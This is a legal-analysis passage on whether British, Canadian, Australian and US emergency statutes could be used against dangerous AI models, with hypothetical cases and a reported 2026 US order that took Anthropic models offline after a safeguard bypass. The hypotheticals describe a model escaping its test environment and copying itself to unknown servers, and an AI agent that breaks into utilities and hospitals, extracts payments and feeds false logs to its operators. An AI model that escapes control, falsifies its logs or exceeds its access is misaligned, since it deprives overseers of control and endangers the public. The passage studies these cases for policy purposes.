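The file should therefore record which version of the model the laboratory tested, how many attempts it made, whether the developer's safeguards were on, and how the simulation differed from a real network. It should also show that the stolen weights belong to the tested version. If they belong to an older and weaker model, the test provides little evidence about the danger from the theft.

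### Secret evidence, conflicting advice and a company's word

A minister may not want to publish a test report that explains how to attack a power network. The statement can describe the danger in general terms, but a court may need the details. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a British judge can hear evidence in private, without the challenger present, if disclosing it would damage national security. A security-cleared lawyer represents the challenger's interests but generally cannot discuss the secret material with the challenger.

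This procedure does not protect a company's commercial secrets for their own sake, but a judge might let only named lawyers and experts read them. The government can also ask to withhold a document from the case altogether, but then it cannot use the document to defend its decision.

In the 2004 detention case, the Lords did not read the secret evidence, so their deference rested partly on the work of the specialist tribunal judges who had. Four days after the judgment, a government statement in Hansard stressed that the tribunal had full access to the intelligence and had tested the assessment of the emergency. An AI case would need somebody to do similar work, and a judge reading thousands of lines of test logs would probably need an independent expert.

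In a separate Canadian case, according to the Federal Court of Appeal, the attorney general asked to let the trial judge read an unredacted record that the challenger, a civil liberties group, could not see. The group objected. In an AI case, the company that owned the model might already know most of the secret evidence, but an outside challenger, such as a data-centre customer, would not.

A minister who receives conflicting advice can still act. If AISI thought a model could disable a power network and the network's engineers disagreed, the minister could prefer either view. The file should include the reasons for the choice, especially if the minister rejected the advice of the body with the most relevant expertise. Keeping doubts in the file is also better than removing them. The warning in the Canadian memorandum was awkward for the government, but the lack of evidence did far more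 damage.

A minister may rely on a company's word when there is no time to check it. If there is time, *Tameside* suggests asking for the logs, speaking to the engineers who wrote them, and having AISI repeat the most important test. The same applies when a company says its model is safe. The minister should try to confirm an anonymous employee's warning elsewhere, since the Canadian judges gave little weight to "vague reports from unidentified sources".

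### Errors that would probably undo the decision

Applying the wrong legal test is probably the most serious error. A minister satisfied only that AI might someday cause a catastrophe would not have decided that an emergency was occurring or about to occur, however good the evidence was.

British courts can also set aside a decision based on a clear mistake about an important fact, such as a belief that thieves had taken a model when the developer had only moved its files. Judges are less likely to intervene over a detail. For example, a court would normally refuse to quash the regulations if the minister wrote that a test had succeeded seven times when the true figure was six, but would very probably have made the same regulations without the error.

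A decision is nearly as vulnerable to challenge if the decision-maker ignored an obvious line of inquiry that there was time to pursue. The clearest example would be a minister who knew that AISI was due to report the next morning, had no reason to fear harm overnight, and signed the regulations that evening.

Leaving out the section 20(5) statement would probably make the regulations invalid. The Act requires ministers to consult the devolved governments but provides that failing to do so "shall not affect the validity of regulations", and it contains no such exception for the statement. Regulations with a clumsily worded statement would be more likely to survive if the statement identified the emergency and contained the declarations.

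The regulations would not be unlawful just because the alarm turned out to be false. If engineers found the stolen copy a week later and discovered that nobody had run it, a court would still judge the minister on what was known, and what the minister could reasonably have found out, when the regulations were made.

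## Urgency, necessity and whether another law would do

Even if a dangerous model is about to cause an emergency, the British Act allows a minister to make emergency regulations only if they are necessary and urgently needed. The regulations may not meet these conditions if an existing law would deal with the danger or if Parliament has time to pass a new one.

### The British conditions

Section 21(3) of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires that it be "necessary to make provision" to prevent, control or mitigate an aspect or effect of the emergency. This condition concerns the proposed rule, not the size of the danger. Even if everyone agreed that a model running only on servers in Oregon threatened Britain, a British regulation ordering its shutdown would probably achieve nothing, so a minister could hardly call the regulation necessary.

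Section 21(4) also requires the need for the rule to be urgent, though the harm itself can be some way off. If a company will publish a model's weights on Thursday, the need for a rule against publishing them is urgent even if nobody is likely to misuse them before spring.

Subsection (5) covers a rule that would repeat what an existing Act says. Breaking into a computer network is already a crime, for example, so a regulation against hacking with a stolen model would add little. Subsection (6) covers a rule that ministers could make under another existing Act, such as an order against sending weights abroad.

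In either case, the rule still counts as necessary if relying on the existing law would risk serious delay, if ministers would risk serious delay by checking whether that law would work, or if the law "might be insufficiently effective". Both lists begin with "in particular", so other reasons may also count.

These tests are fairly generous to ministers. "Might" is a low standard, and ministers can rely on a legal doubt they have had no time to resolve. In a committee debate reproduced in *Conditions for making emergency regulations*, an MP who called himself a cautious lawyer found it "curious" that doubt could be enough. He thought the government had plenty of lawyers to tell it what its powers were, and saw no need to "encourage laziness". His objection has some force for AI, because officials could work out now which laws cover a model's weights. If they neglect to do so, the remaining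 doubt could help ministers satisfy the condition.

### Canada's stricter wording

Canada's Emergencies Act puts a similar condition in its definition of a national emergency. A situation that another federal law can deal with effectively is not a national emergency, however serious it is. In Britain it would still be an emergency, but ministers could not make a rule that existing law made unnecessary.

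The Canadian condition is also harder to meet than the British one, because other laws must be unable to deal with the situation effectively, while in Britain it is enough that they might not be effective enough. In the 2024 ruling on the Ottawa protests, Justice Mosley called the Act a tool of last resort, which the cabinet could not use merely because it was convenient or might work better than other tools. The day before the declaration, police had used ordinary powers and a court injunction to clear the blockade of the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest of the affected border crossings.

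If an existing Canadian law let officials disconnect a data centre within a day, and a day was soon enough, the cabinet could not declare an emergency just to do it within an hour. On the same facts, British ministers would have a better chance of justifying emergency powers if they could show that the model might copy itself elsewhere during that day.

### Why ministers did not use the Act against COVID-19

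The fullest argument about these conditions took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 19 March 2020 Jacob Rees-Mogg, the Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that the 2004 Act would not have worked because "the problem was known about early enough for it not to qualify". He added that if the government had time to introduce emergency legislation, it must have known about the problem too far in advance for the Act to apply (Hansard, *Business of the House*, 2020).

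Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, gave a similar explanation that April. He said the Act was for "an unexpected bolt from the blue", not for a developing threat, according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020). He feared that someone would challenge its use in court because the government had foreseen some of what it would need.

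Others in government put it differently. Katharine Hammond, the official in charge of civil contingencies, told the committee that the "spirit" of the Act made it a last resort. Penny Mordaunt, the Paymaster General, said the decision was legal, not political. But in a later letter Mordaunt pointed out that regulations under the Act would have needed Parliament's approval within seven days and renewal every 30, and that courts could have struck them down. The committee found it troubling that a minister would give the Act's safeguards as a reason for avoiding it.

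### The lawyers' replies

David Davis, a Conservative MP who had sat through the debates on the 2004 Act, disputed Rees-Mogg's account the same afternoon and asked for the opinion of the Speaker's Counsel (Hansard, 2020). The counsel, Daniel Greenberg, had drafted the Act. He replied that it was "clearly capable of being applied" to coronavirus, and Davis read out the reply four days later (Hansard, *Coronavirus Bill*, 2020).

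A drafter's opinion does not bind a court, and Greenberg did not claim that every possible measure would satisfy section 21. But the legal experts the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee consulted all thought the government had misread the Act. Aileen McHarg, a professor of public law at Durham University, told the committee that a pandemic plainly fell within the definition of an emergency. The committee also noted that section 21 refers only to existing legislation, not to laws that Parliament could still pass.

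Rees-Mogg's reading is hard to reconcile with the planning duties in Part 1 of the Act. If a foreseen danger could not qualify, the powers in Part 2 could be used only in emergencies that nobody had planned for. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, pointed out that pandemics had been at the top of the national risk register since 2008, in evidence published as the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Constitutional implications of Covid19* (2020).

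Earlier planners had also thought the government could use the 2004 Act for an emergency it had foreseen. Steve Brine, a former health minister, recalled in the Commons that there had been a draft bill for an influenza pandemic. If there was no chance to bring it before Parliament, the plan was to turn its clauses into regulations under the Act.

The government had a better argument about urgency. If Parliament can make a rule before it is needed, the need for emergency regulations is not urgent, though section 21 does not say so expressly. That argument depends on when the rule is needed, regardless of when ministers first heard of the danger. A health minister described three and a half weeks of intense work drafting the Coronavirus Bill, which became law within a week of its introduction. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee thought the 2004 Act could have been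 a "stop-gap" to give Parliament longer to examine the bill.

The availability of another law was also a powerful objection to using the 2004 Act, though ministers hardly used it. The government made its lockdown rules under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which allowed it to act immediately. Baroness Hale, a former president of the Supreme Court, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that section 21(5) barred use of the 2004 Act unless relying on existing law would risk serious delay. Lord Sumption said it could be used "only if no other statutory power exists". Both descriptions are too strict, because section 21(5) can also be met when existing law might not be effective enough.

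Sumption also thought that the 1984 Act did not authorise restrictions on healthy people. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in December 2020, the day before he gave evidence. But in March of that year nobody could be sure what a court would decide, and there was little time to find out. Ministers could have used that doubt to justify relying on the 2004 Act.

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) treated legal doubt as something that deters governments from using the 2004 Act. It called section 21(5) a practical limitation because there will nearly always be some uncertainty about how fast other laws would work, and governments dislike uncertainty. Moosavian, Walker and Blick (2021) replied in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK* that no minister had claimed to be blocked by the section. The 1984 Act was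 still a better reason than Rees-Mogg's for not using emergency regulations to impose a lockdown. Once the Court of Appeal had confirmed that the 1984 Act was sufficient, it would have been difficult to argue that new lockdown rules under the 2004 Act were necessary.

### Long-standing warnings and new findings about AI

If Rees-Mogg was right, an AI catastrophe would be among the dangers least suited to the 2004 Act, because researchers have warned of one for years and the heads of leading AI companies have done so publicly since at least 2023. Louder warnings would further weaken the government's legal position, which would give ministers a reason not to welcome them.

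On the better reading, the test is whether Parliament could have passed the particular rule in time. Years of warning weaken the case for using emergency regulations to make a broad measure, such as a general power to inspect AI laboratories. A minister who did so would have to explain why the power could not wait for a bill.

By contrast, a sudden finding about one model can create an urgent need for a rule. Suppose the AI Security Institute discovers on a Monday that a British company's new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The company plans to publish the weights on Wednesday and refuses to wait. The general danger has been known for years, but until Monday nobody had a reason to stop this particular publication, and two days is very little time to pass an Act.

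If the company planned to publish in six weeks, ministers would probably have to ask Parliament to pass a bill. The Coronavirus Act took roughly a month from the start of drafting, and a bill to stop one publication would be far shorter. With ten days left, whether a bill could pass in time would depend on whether Parliament was sitting and how much the parties agreed. Emergency regulations might then be justified to stop the company from publishing the weights while Parliament debated a bill.

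A finding is also less persuasive if the ability it describes is not new. If the institute had reported the same ability in three earlier models that were already public, the fourth report would not create much urgency. It would also be doubtful whether stopping the fourth model was necessary, since anyone who wanted the ability could get it from the other three.

The Act requires the need to be urgent, whoever is at fault, so a government can meet the test even if it ignored the warnings and helped to create the urgency. Some people might argue that it should not benefit from its own delay, but a court that refused the power for that reason would leave the public exposed to the danger. The better remedy is for Parliament to refuse to renew the regulations after 30 days and insist on a proper law.

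### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

In June 2026 the US government stopped two AI models without declaring an emergency. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with tasks such as cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

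At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone.

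The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method essentially involved asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws.

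The finding had come from researchers at Amazon who, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Nobody had found a universal bypass that would unlock the model's hacking abilities.

Anthropic complied but objected. It said that nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that had "led to a harmful result", and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. It also said other public models could find the same flaws. In its later tests, several less capable models did find them, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

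This account comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back. Officials might have feared that the same technique would work for much more serious requests, although Anthropic said it had exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities. If the company's tests were right, withdrawing Fable 5 was hardly necessary, because attackers could already get the same ability from other models.

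Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". But Perez notes that an executive order from earlier that month had expressly withheld authority for compulsory approval of new models.

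### Stopping a model without an emergency

The government relied on export control law. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that the letter gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the Commerce Department inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because foreign military intelligence bodies might use them. Just Security explained that the department often sends letters of this kind, known as "is-informed" letters, to American companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

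Neither ground requires an emergency. Officials did not have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, that existing law was inadequate, or that anyone had been harmed. They also did not consult other agencies through a formal review. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no such review was required.

Lawyers disagreed about whether export law extended this far. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers, not its weights, so it is unclear what the company has exported. Rozenshtein suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if someone needed its information to make a controlled product. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog replied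 that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not specify which controlled products their answers might help make.

American export controls once depended on emergency powers too. After the main export statute lapsed in August 2001, presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency under IEEPA and renewing it every year, until Congress removed the need for an emergency by passing an ordinary law, the 2018 Act. A similar letter in 2017 would therefore have rested on a declared emergency, although that emergency concerned foreign access to American technology in general.

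A British minister would find emergency regulations harder to justify if he or she could already order a model offline the same day by letter. Using that power would cause no serious delay, so the minister would have to argue that the letter might not be effective enough, or that there was no time to settle whether it was lawful.

The first argument would often be a good one. The American order nominally applied to foreigners, and it cut off everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A company that could verify nationality could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. The order also relied on the company's cooperation, so a similar order would do little about a model that had already copied itself to unknown servers.

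OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest, and Perez notes that the delay rested only on voluntary agreements. If a company will wait when ministers ask, a regulation forcing it to wait is probably unnecessary, unless there is reason to think it will change its mind.

A strict necessity test can push a government towards another law, which may have weaker safeguards. British emergency regulations need a public statement and Parliament's prompt approval, whereas the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days without a vote or a published explanation. The House of Lords Constitution Committee made a similar complaint about the COVID-19 response, finding the safeguards in the 1984 Act "inferior" to those in the 2004 Act.

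This is not a good reason to drop the necessity condition. Export controls and public health laws are narrower than emergency regulations, which can change almost any Act of Parliament. It would be better to add safeguards to the ordinary powers, such as a duty to give reasons and a short time limit, so that governments have less to gain by avoiding the emergency statute.

### Comparable British powers

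Britain has no general law for stopping a dangerous AI model. Like the American letter, its export controls let officials tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence, for example because it might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. That could stop a British company from sending a model's weights abroad, but not from running the model in Britain. British law also does not generally treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a letter like Anthropic's would have a narrower effect.

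The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo deals that give somebody control of a sensitive company or asset. They could use it to stop a hostile buyer from taking over a British AI laboratory, but it would not help if the danger came from the laboratory's own model and no deal was involved.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is more relevant. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would let a minister direct regulated organisations to act to protect national security. These organisations include operators of essential services, large data centres, and many providers of cloud computing and outsourced IT. Building AI models would not by itself make a developer a regulated organisation, but a minister might be able to direct the data centre where a model runs. A separate proposed clause would deal with shutting down AI in an emergency.

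A power in a bill does not count as existing law under section 21(6), which refers to rules that ministers could make under an enactment. But once such a power was in force, ministers who wanted to disconnect a data centre by emergency regulation would have to explain why a direction under it might not be enough. They could still use regulations for what the direction could not cover, such as searching the premises of a company outside the regulated sectors.

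## Three cases tested against four statutes

Three hypothetical cases show how the elements of a trigger work together. No court has ruled on facts like these, so the results are legal analysis, not settled law. The statutes are the UK's Civil Contingencies Act, Canada's Emergencies Act, Australia's National Emergency Declaration Act 2020 and IEEPA, the American economic emergency statute.

### The facts

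**The secure model.** Government testers give an unreleased model a replica of the control software for part of a power grid. In eight of ten attempts, the model cuts power to areas where two million people live, and the grid's engineers think repairs would take three days. The company that developed the model keeps its weights on well-guarded servers and has set no release date.

**The escaped model.** A model escapes its test environment and copies itself to rented servers at several hosting companies, some at home and some abroad. The developer deletes eleven copies, but its logs show others, and it cannot locate them all. Earlier tests showed that the model could break into weakly defended business networks. It has done no damage, and nobody has seen it attack anything since it escaped.

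**The joint warning**

The heads of six AI companies write that AI will probably cause a catastrophe within two years. They do not name a model or explain how the catastrophe would happen.

Assume that all of this is true and that the decision-maker knows it. Assume also that the secure model and the escaped model come from domestic developers, British when the British Act applies and American when IEEPA does.

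The elements come in the same order in every test: event, harm, timing or likelihood, evidence and belief, and need for the power. IEEPA's foreign-source requirement falls under the event because it concerns where the danger comes from. The deciding element is the first that probably fails or, if none probably fails, the most doubtful.

### The results

"Arguable" means that a court could reasonably read the statute's wording either way. Under IEEPA, a court might never consider the question, because American judges rarely review a president's finding of an emergency.

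| Case | UK | Canada | Australia | US (IEEPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure model | Probably not met. Event: a guarded model does not yet threaten damage | Probably not met. Event: no real or imminent accident | Probably not met. Timing: no emergency is likely yet | Probably not met. Event: the source is domestic |
| Escaped model | Arguable. Harm: the damage may not be serious enough | Probably not met. Harm: too little danger to life, health or safety | Arguable. Harm: it may not be "likely" | Arguable. Event: copies abroad may or may not make the source foreign |
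| Joint warning | Probably not met. Event: the letter identifies none | Probably not met. Event: the letter identifies no listed cause | Arguable. Timing: two years may be too long | Arguable. Event: foreign developers may or may not be a substantial source |

None of the twelve results is "probably met". The secure model does worst, although the evidence about it is the most precise.

### The secure model

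Under the British Act, the harm would be easy to establish, since a three-day blackout for two million people is a serious disruption of the energy supply. Ministers could also argue that the model's existence is a situation that "may cause" such a blackout, so the emergency is already occurring.

The weakness of this argument is that the model is dangerous but guarded, like a well-run nuclear power station, and nothing has made it less secure. Even if a judge accepted that an emergency existed, ministers would struggle to show an urgent need for new rules while the weights stayed where they were.

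Officials have noticed a gap at this early stage. Roger Hargreaves, who runs the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told peers on the National Resilience Committee in July that the government was considering whether it needed powers over a business "doing something that might lead to an emergency" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He was talking about private companies generally, but the description would fit the secure model's developer well.

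The secure model does not meet the definition of a public welfare emergency in Canada's Emergencies Act because there is no real or imminent accident. If the blackout would mainly affect one province, the cabinet also could not declare a public welfare emergency unless the province had indicated that the emergency was beyond its capacity or authority.

Australia's test is whether an emergency is likely, and a successful attack on a replica does not make an attack on the real grid likely while the weights are secure. The Australian Government's *National Emergency (2022 New South Wales Floods) Declaration 2022* (2022) described floods that were already "causing extensive damage to property", so it is not a precedent for declaring an emergency because of a test result.

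The closest published analysis for IEEPA is about compulsory testing. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) asked whether the president could make American companies submit their models for government review. They dismissed IEEPA because using it would require a stretched interpretation that courts would probably not accept. They did not explain why the interpretation would be stretched, but the foreign-source requirement is an obvious problem.

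Ball and Frazier found a more promising power in the Homeland Security Act. In their scenario, government testers find, before a model is released, that it would expose critical infrastructure to attack. The head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, must then decide whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier thought the mass release of such a model would probably count as a significant incident.

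The secure model has no release date, so it would probably fail that test too. It could pass if the company announced a release for the following week. CISA would then gain only the power to fund help for possible victims, such as checks for weaknesses in their networks, though that might be what the grid operator needs most.

A president might also claim a power under the Constitution rather than a statute. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) notes that the Constitution gives presidents no express emergency powers, that modern presidents have increasingly claimed inherent ones, and that the Supreme Court has said little about whether these exist.

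### The escaped model

The British result for the escaped model is the hardest in the table to determine, because it is unclear whether the missing copies threaten serious damage. Ministers would not need to argue that anything was "about to occur", since the escape is an event that has already happened and the missing copies are a continuing situation.

The government's best argument is that the model has already acted against its developer's wishes and can break into networks. Some weakly defended networks belong to clinics and small water companies, so the copies may cause illness or disrupt a water supply. Judges would probably defer to a minister's prediction of what the copies might do, especially if delay gave the copies more time to spread.

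Opponents would reply that the damage must be *serious* and affect at least a whole region, whereas the tests covered ordinary businesses, not hospitals or power stations. If the ability to break into poorly protected computers were enough, almost any new worm would count as an emergency. The WannaCry worm disrupted dozens of hospital trusts in England in May 2017, and ministers did not use the Act.

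The government has a slightly better argument, because a worm does only what its author programmed, whereas nobody knows what the copies will do next. But that uncertainty also weakens the evidence of serious damage. If engineers found that one deleted copy had collected passwords for a hospital network, the result would probably change to "probably met".

The need for new rules would be easier to show. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel says Britain has "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* sets out a proposed clause that would let ministers receive powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency".

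Even if that clause were law, ministers would not know which data centre to shut down. They could still argue that they needed emergency regulations requiring every hosting company to search its servers. A rule that only cut off electricity would be harder to justify. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if a system can re-establish itself faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

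Their own scenario is the nearest published one, but it involves much more harm. Over several weeks, an AI agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives false logs to the firm running it. British ministers could probably show that this meets the definition of an emergency, because the agent could disrupt energy and health services.

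Waiting for facts that strong is risky because the false logs keep the firm's own monitoring from showing anything while the agent spreads. Colgan and colleagues also warn that people might not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. With the escaped model, ministers could act earlier, but their legal case would be weaker.

Canada's wording produces a different result. A court might accept the escape as a "real" accident, and the definition of a public welfare emergency includes danger to property and breakdowns in essential services. But the situation must also meet the Act's general definition, which here requires a serious danger to the "lives, health or safety of Canadians".

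A model whose only known dangerous ability is breaking into business networks endangers property more than lives. The cabinet could argue that the tests might have missed worse abilities, but the appeal court criticized speculation in the 2022 declaration, so this argument would probably not amount to reasonable grounds.

In Australia, the escape is an emergency that has arguably "recently occurred", and the Act covers damage to property and disruption of an essential service. The question is whether the escape is likely to cause harm of national significance. The government would have a fair case if "likely" means a real chance, but a poor one if it means more probable than not.

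Australia's National Emergency Declaration Act 2020 has an unusual need requirement. A declaration must be desirable for the purposes of at least one provision on a list of more than 30 entries, which range from airport curfews and patents to the security of critical infrastructure. The list includes the prime minister's power under the same Act to demand information from government bodies. A prime minister could easily say that this power would help, so the requirement excludes very little. However, the declaration would not by itself let anybody search a hosting company's servers.

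The IEEPA result depends on what "source" means. The government would argue that a threat's source is wherever the dangerous thing is, so copies running in foreign data centres are a foreign threat even if an American company built the original. The statute allows for mixed cases, since only a "substantial part" of the source has to be abroad. Opponents would answer that the source is where the threat originated, and that on the government's reading any American criminal could become a foreign threat by renting a server abroad.

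Both readings are reasonable, but the government also has a problem of proof. The developer does not know where the missing copies are, so the president could rely only on the locations of the deleted ones. Those locations would be a decent basis for an estimate if nine of the eleven deleted copies had been abroad, but not if only two had been.

A president might avoid the argument by relying on the emergency Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. But IEEPA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires a new declaration for "any new threat". Biden treated foreign customers' use of AI as part of the existing hacking threat, but nobody abroad is directing the escaped model, so a new declaration would be safer.

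### The joint warning

British ministers could not satisfy the Act with the joint warning alone, because it describes only the general progress of AI and no specific event. The six signatories may be right, and they may know more than anyone in government, but their expertise cannot substitute for an event. The Canadian cabinet would have the same problem, because it could not tell from the warning whether to expect an accident, a disease or something else.

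The Australian result is closer. The Act sets no date by which a likely emergency must occur, and the letter says that a catastrophe is probable. The government could add that one of the Act's stated objects is to help the Commonwealth prepare for emergencies, which takes time. On a literal reading, a prime minister who believed the letter could be satisfied that an emergency was likely to occur.

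The best reply comes from the rules on duration, which limit a declaration to three months. The government can extend it only if the emergency "has recently occurred or is occurring". The words "likely to occur" appear in the section on making a declaration but not in the section on extending one. This suggests that Parliament expected a likely emergency either to begin within about three months or to stop justifying a declaration.

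The government could answer that the Act does not expressly forbid a second declaration when the first expires. But covering two years would take eight declarations in a row, which would make the limit on extensions pointless. The opponents therefore have the better argument, though not a conclusive one. A prime minister would also have to specify the circumstances that gave rise to the emergency, which would be difficult when the signatories had not explained them.

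The joint warning fits IEEPA better than the secure model does, although the warning is much vaguer, because a warning about AI in general also covers foreign developers. A president could say that a substantial part of the threat comes from Chinese laboratories, and could cite Biden's 2023 emergency over other countries' progress in sensitive technologies. IEEPA does not require the harm to be imminent, so the two-year period would matter little.

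The argument against this is that the letter names no foreign company and several of the world's leading developers are American. Biden's declaration also concerned particular countries' military and intelligence uses of technology, not a catastrophe that any developer might cause. A president would need separate evidence about foreign laboratories, and the declaration would rest more on that evidence than on the letter.

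Even a valid declaration would do little to slow American companies. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* notes that in June 2026 the government used export control law to take Anthropic's models offline. The government did not rely on IEEPA.

An order against publishing AI research would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) discuss a proposed law that would make some AI research secret. They expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. The government would then have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A letter about an unspecified catastrophe within two years would probably fail that test, even if it had been enough for an emergency declaration. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, so an order about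 a particular model would stand a better chance.

### If thieves steal the weights

If thieves stole the secure model's weights, the British result would change from "probably not met" to "probably met". Unknown people would then have a copy of a model with a tested ability to disrupt energy supplies, and ministers could urgently need rules for finding it. The thieves may only want to sell the copy, but ministers would not have to show that an attack on the grid was more likely than not.

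In Canada, the result depends on who took the weights. A theft is not an accident, so a public welfare emergency would still be hard to establish. If a foreign intelligence service stole them, the cabinet could argue that espionage had created a public order emergency.

If the same foreign government then threatened to use the model unless Canada dropped a trade policy, the cabinet could also consider declaring an international emergency, which can arise from "acts of intimidation or coercion". An ordinary criminal gang probably would not qualify, but a domestic group with political aims might, even if it planned to attack only property, since the Government of Canada has explained that the relevant threats may include serious violence against property.

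An accidental leak could therefore be easier for the Canadian cabinet to treat as an emergency than a theft, even though the danger to the grid might be the same. If an engineer published the weights by mistake, the cabinet could point to a real accident and argue that it had put lives at risk by making a long blackout possible.

Under the Australian statute, a theft would make the result arguable, because an attack would become much more likely, though perhaps still less likely than not. Under IEEPA, the result would change only if the thieves were foreign, in which case it would become "probably met".

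Congress has also authorised sanctions for some foreign thefts and attacks. The U.S. Code's *Confronting asymmetric and malicious cyber activities* covers foreigners responsible for significant cyber activity from abroad that is "reasonably likely to result in" a significant threat to national security. The Code's *Imposition of sanctions with respect to theft of trade secrets of United States persons* covers stolen trade secrets. Sanctions might punish the thieves or deter a buyer, but they would not recover the stolen weights.

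### If the company disputes the finding

The secure model's developer might object that the testers' replica was unrealistic because real grids have a manual control that the model could not override. This objection would not change any of the results in the table, because all four statutes already exclude the secure model for reasons unrelated to the test's accuracy.

The dispute would matter if thieves had also stolen the weights. The British result would then fall to "arguable" if the minister ignored the company's objection, since one call to the grid operator could settle whether the manual control existed. If the operator said there was no manual control, the result would return to "probably met".

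An unanswered objection would probably leave the Canadian cabinet without reasonable grounds, since even the case involving theft by a foreign service was only arguable there. The Australian result would be weaker but still arguable. The IEEPA result would be the least affected, because a foreign service's theft of an advanced model could be an extraordinary threat even if the testers had exaggerated the danger to the grid.

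The developer of the escaped model might instead say that the missing copies are incomplete and cannot run. If so, they would pose little threat. Ministers should have engineers examine a recovered copy before relying on the escape, although one complete copy would keep the British result arguable.

### If a second laboratory confirms it

A second laboratory's confirmation would not help the secure model meet the statutory definitions while its weights stayed secure. Ministers would be surer of what the model could do, but they would still have no threatening event, and the Canadian cabinet would still have no accident.

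Confirmation by a second laboratory would be most useful after a theft and a dispute. It could restore the British result to "probably met" and give a Canadian cabinet the grounds it lacked, but only if the second laboratory built its own replica. If it borrowed the first one, it might repeat the same mistake. Ministers should also consider how long the second test would take, since a week's delay could give the thieves time to sell the weights.

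No laboratory could confirm the joint warning, because the letter contains nothing to test. If a laboratory found a dangerous model, the signatories' fears would be more plausible, but that model would be a separate case with its own facts.

### If the model is abroad

Suppose an American company keeps the secure model in a data centre in Norway. The IEEPA result changes from "probably not met" to "arguable", although the model is just as well guarded. If the developer were foreign too, the source of the threat would clearly be foreign and the result might become "probably met". The president would still have to call a guarded model an "unusual and extraordinary threat", though a court would be unlikely to question that.

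Location matters much less under the other three statutes. The British and Australian Acts both cover events abroad that threaten sufficient harm at home, and Canada's definition of a public welfare emergency does not require the accident to happen in Canada. The secure model would still not qualify as an emergency under any of the three.

In the case of the escaped model, the location of the copies would affect whether the power was needed under the British statute. If every missing copy were on foreign servers, British hosting companies required to search their machines would find nothing. Ministers could instead require British internet providers to block traffic from those servers, but they would have to show that blocking might work before the copies moved to new addresses.

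## Whether definitions should reach forecast harm

Under the present wording, a government that knew of a dangerous but well-guarded model would probably have to wait until something went wrong. Some people consider this a fault in emergency law, and others consider it a safeguard. Judges could change it by reading existing words such as "threatens" broadly, or legislators could write new wording for AI. A broad reading is riskier because the same words also govern strikes and fuel shortages. If a British court held that a worrying test result was enough to show an emergency, ministers could cite the ruling the next time fuel tanker drivers voted on a strike.

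### Emergency powers as a way around the legislature

Frazier worries that early use of emergency powers will become normal, though a single use might do little harm. Suppose a governor closes a data centre for a week because of a test result, and nothing bad happens. The next governor could treat that closure as a precedent and act on a weaker result. Public support would be easy to find. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, which Frazier wrote with Lisa Klaassen (2026), cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

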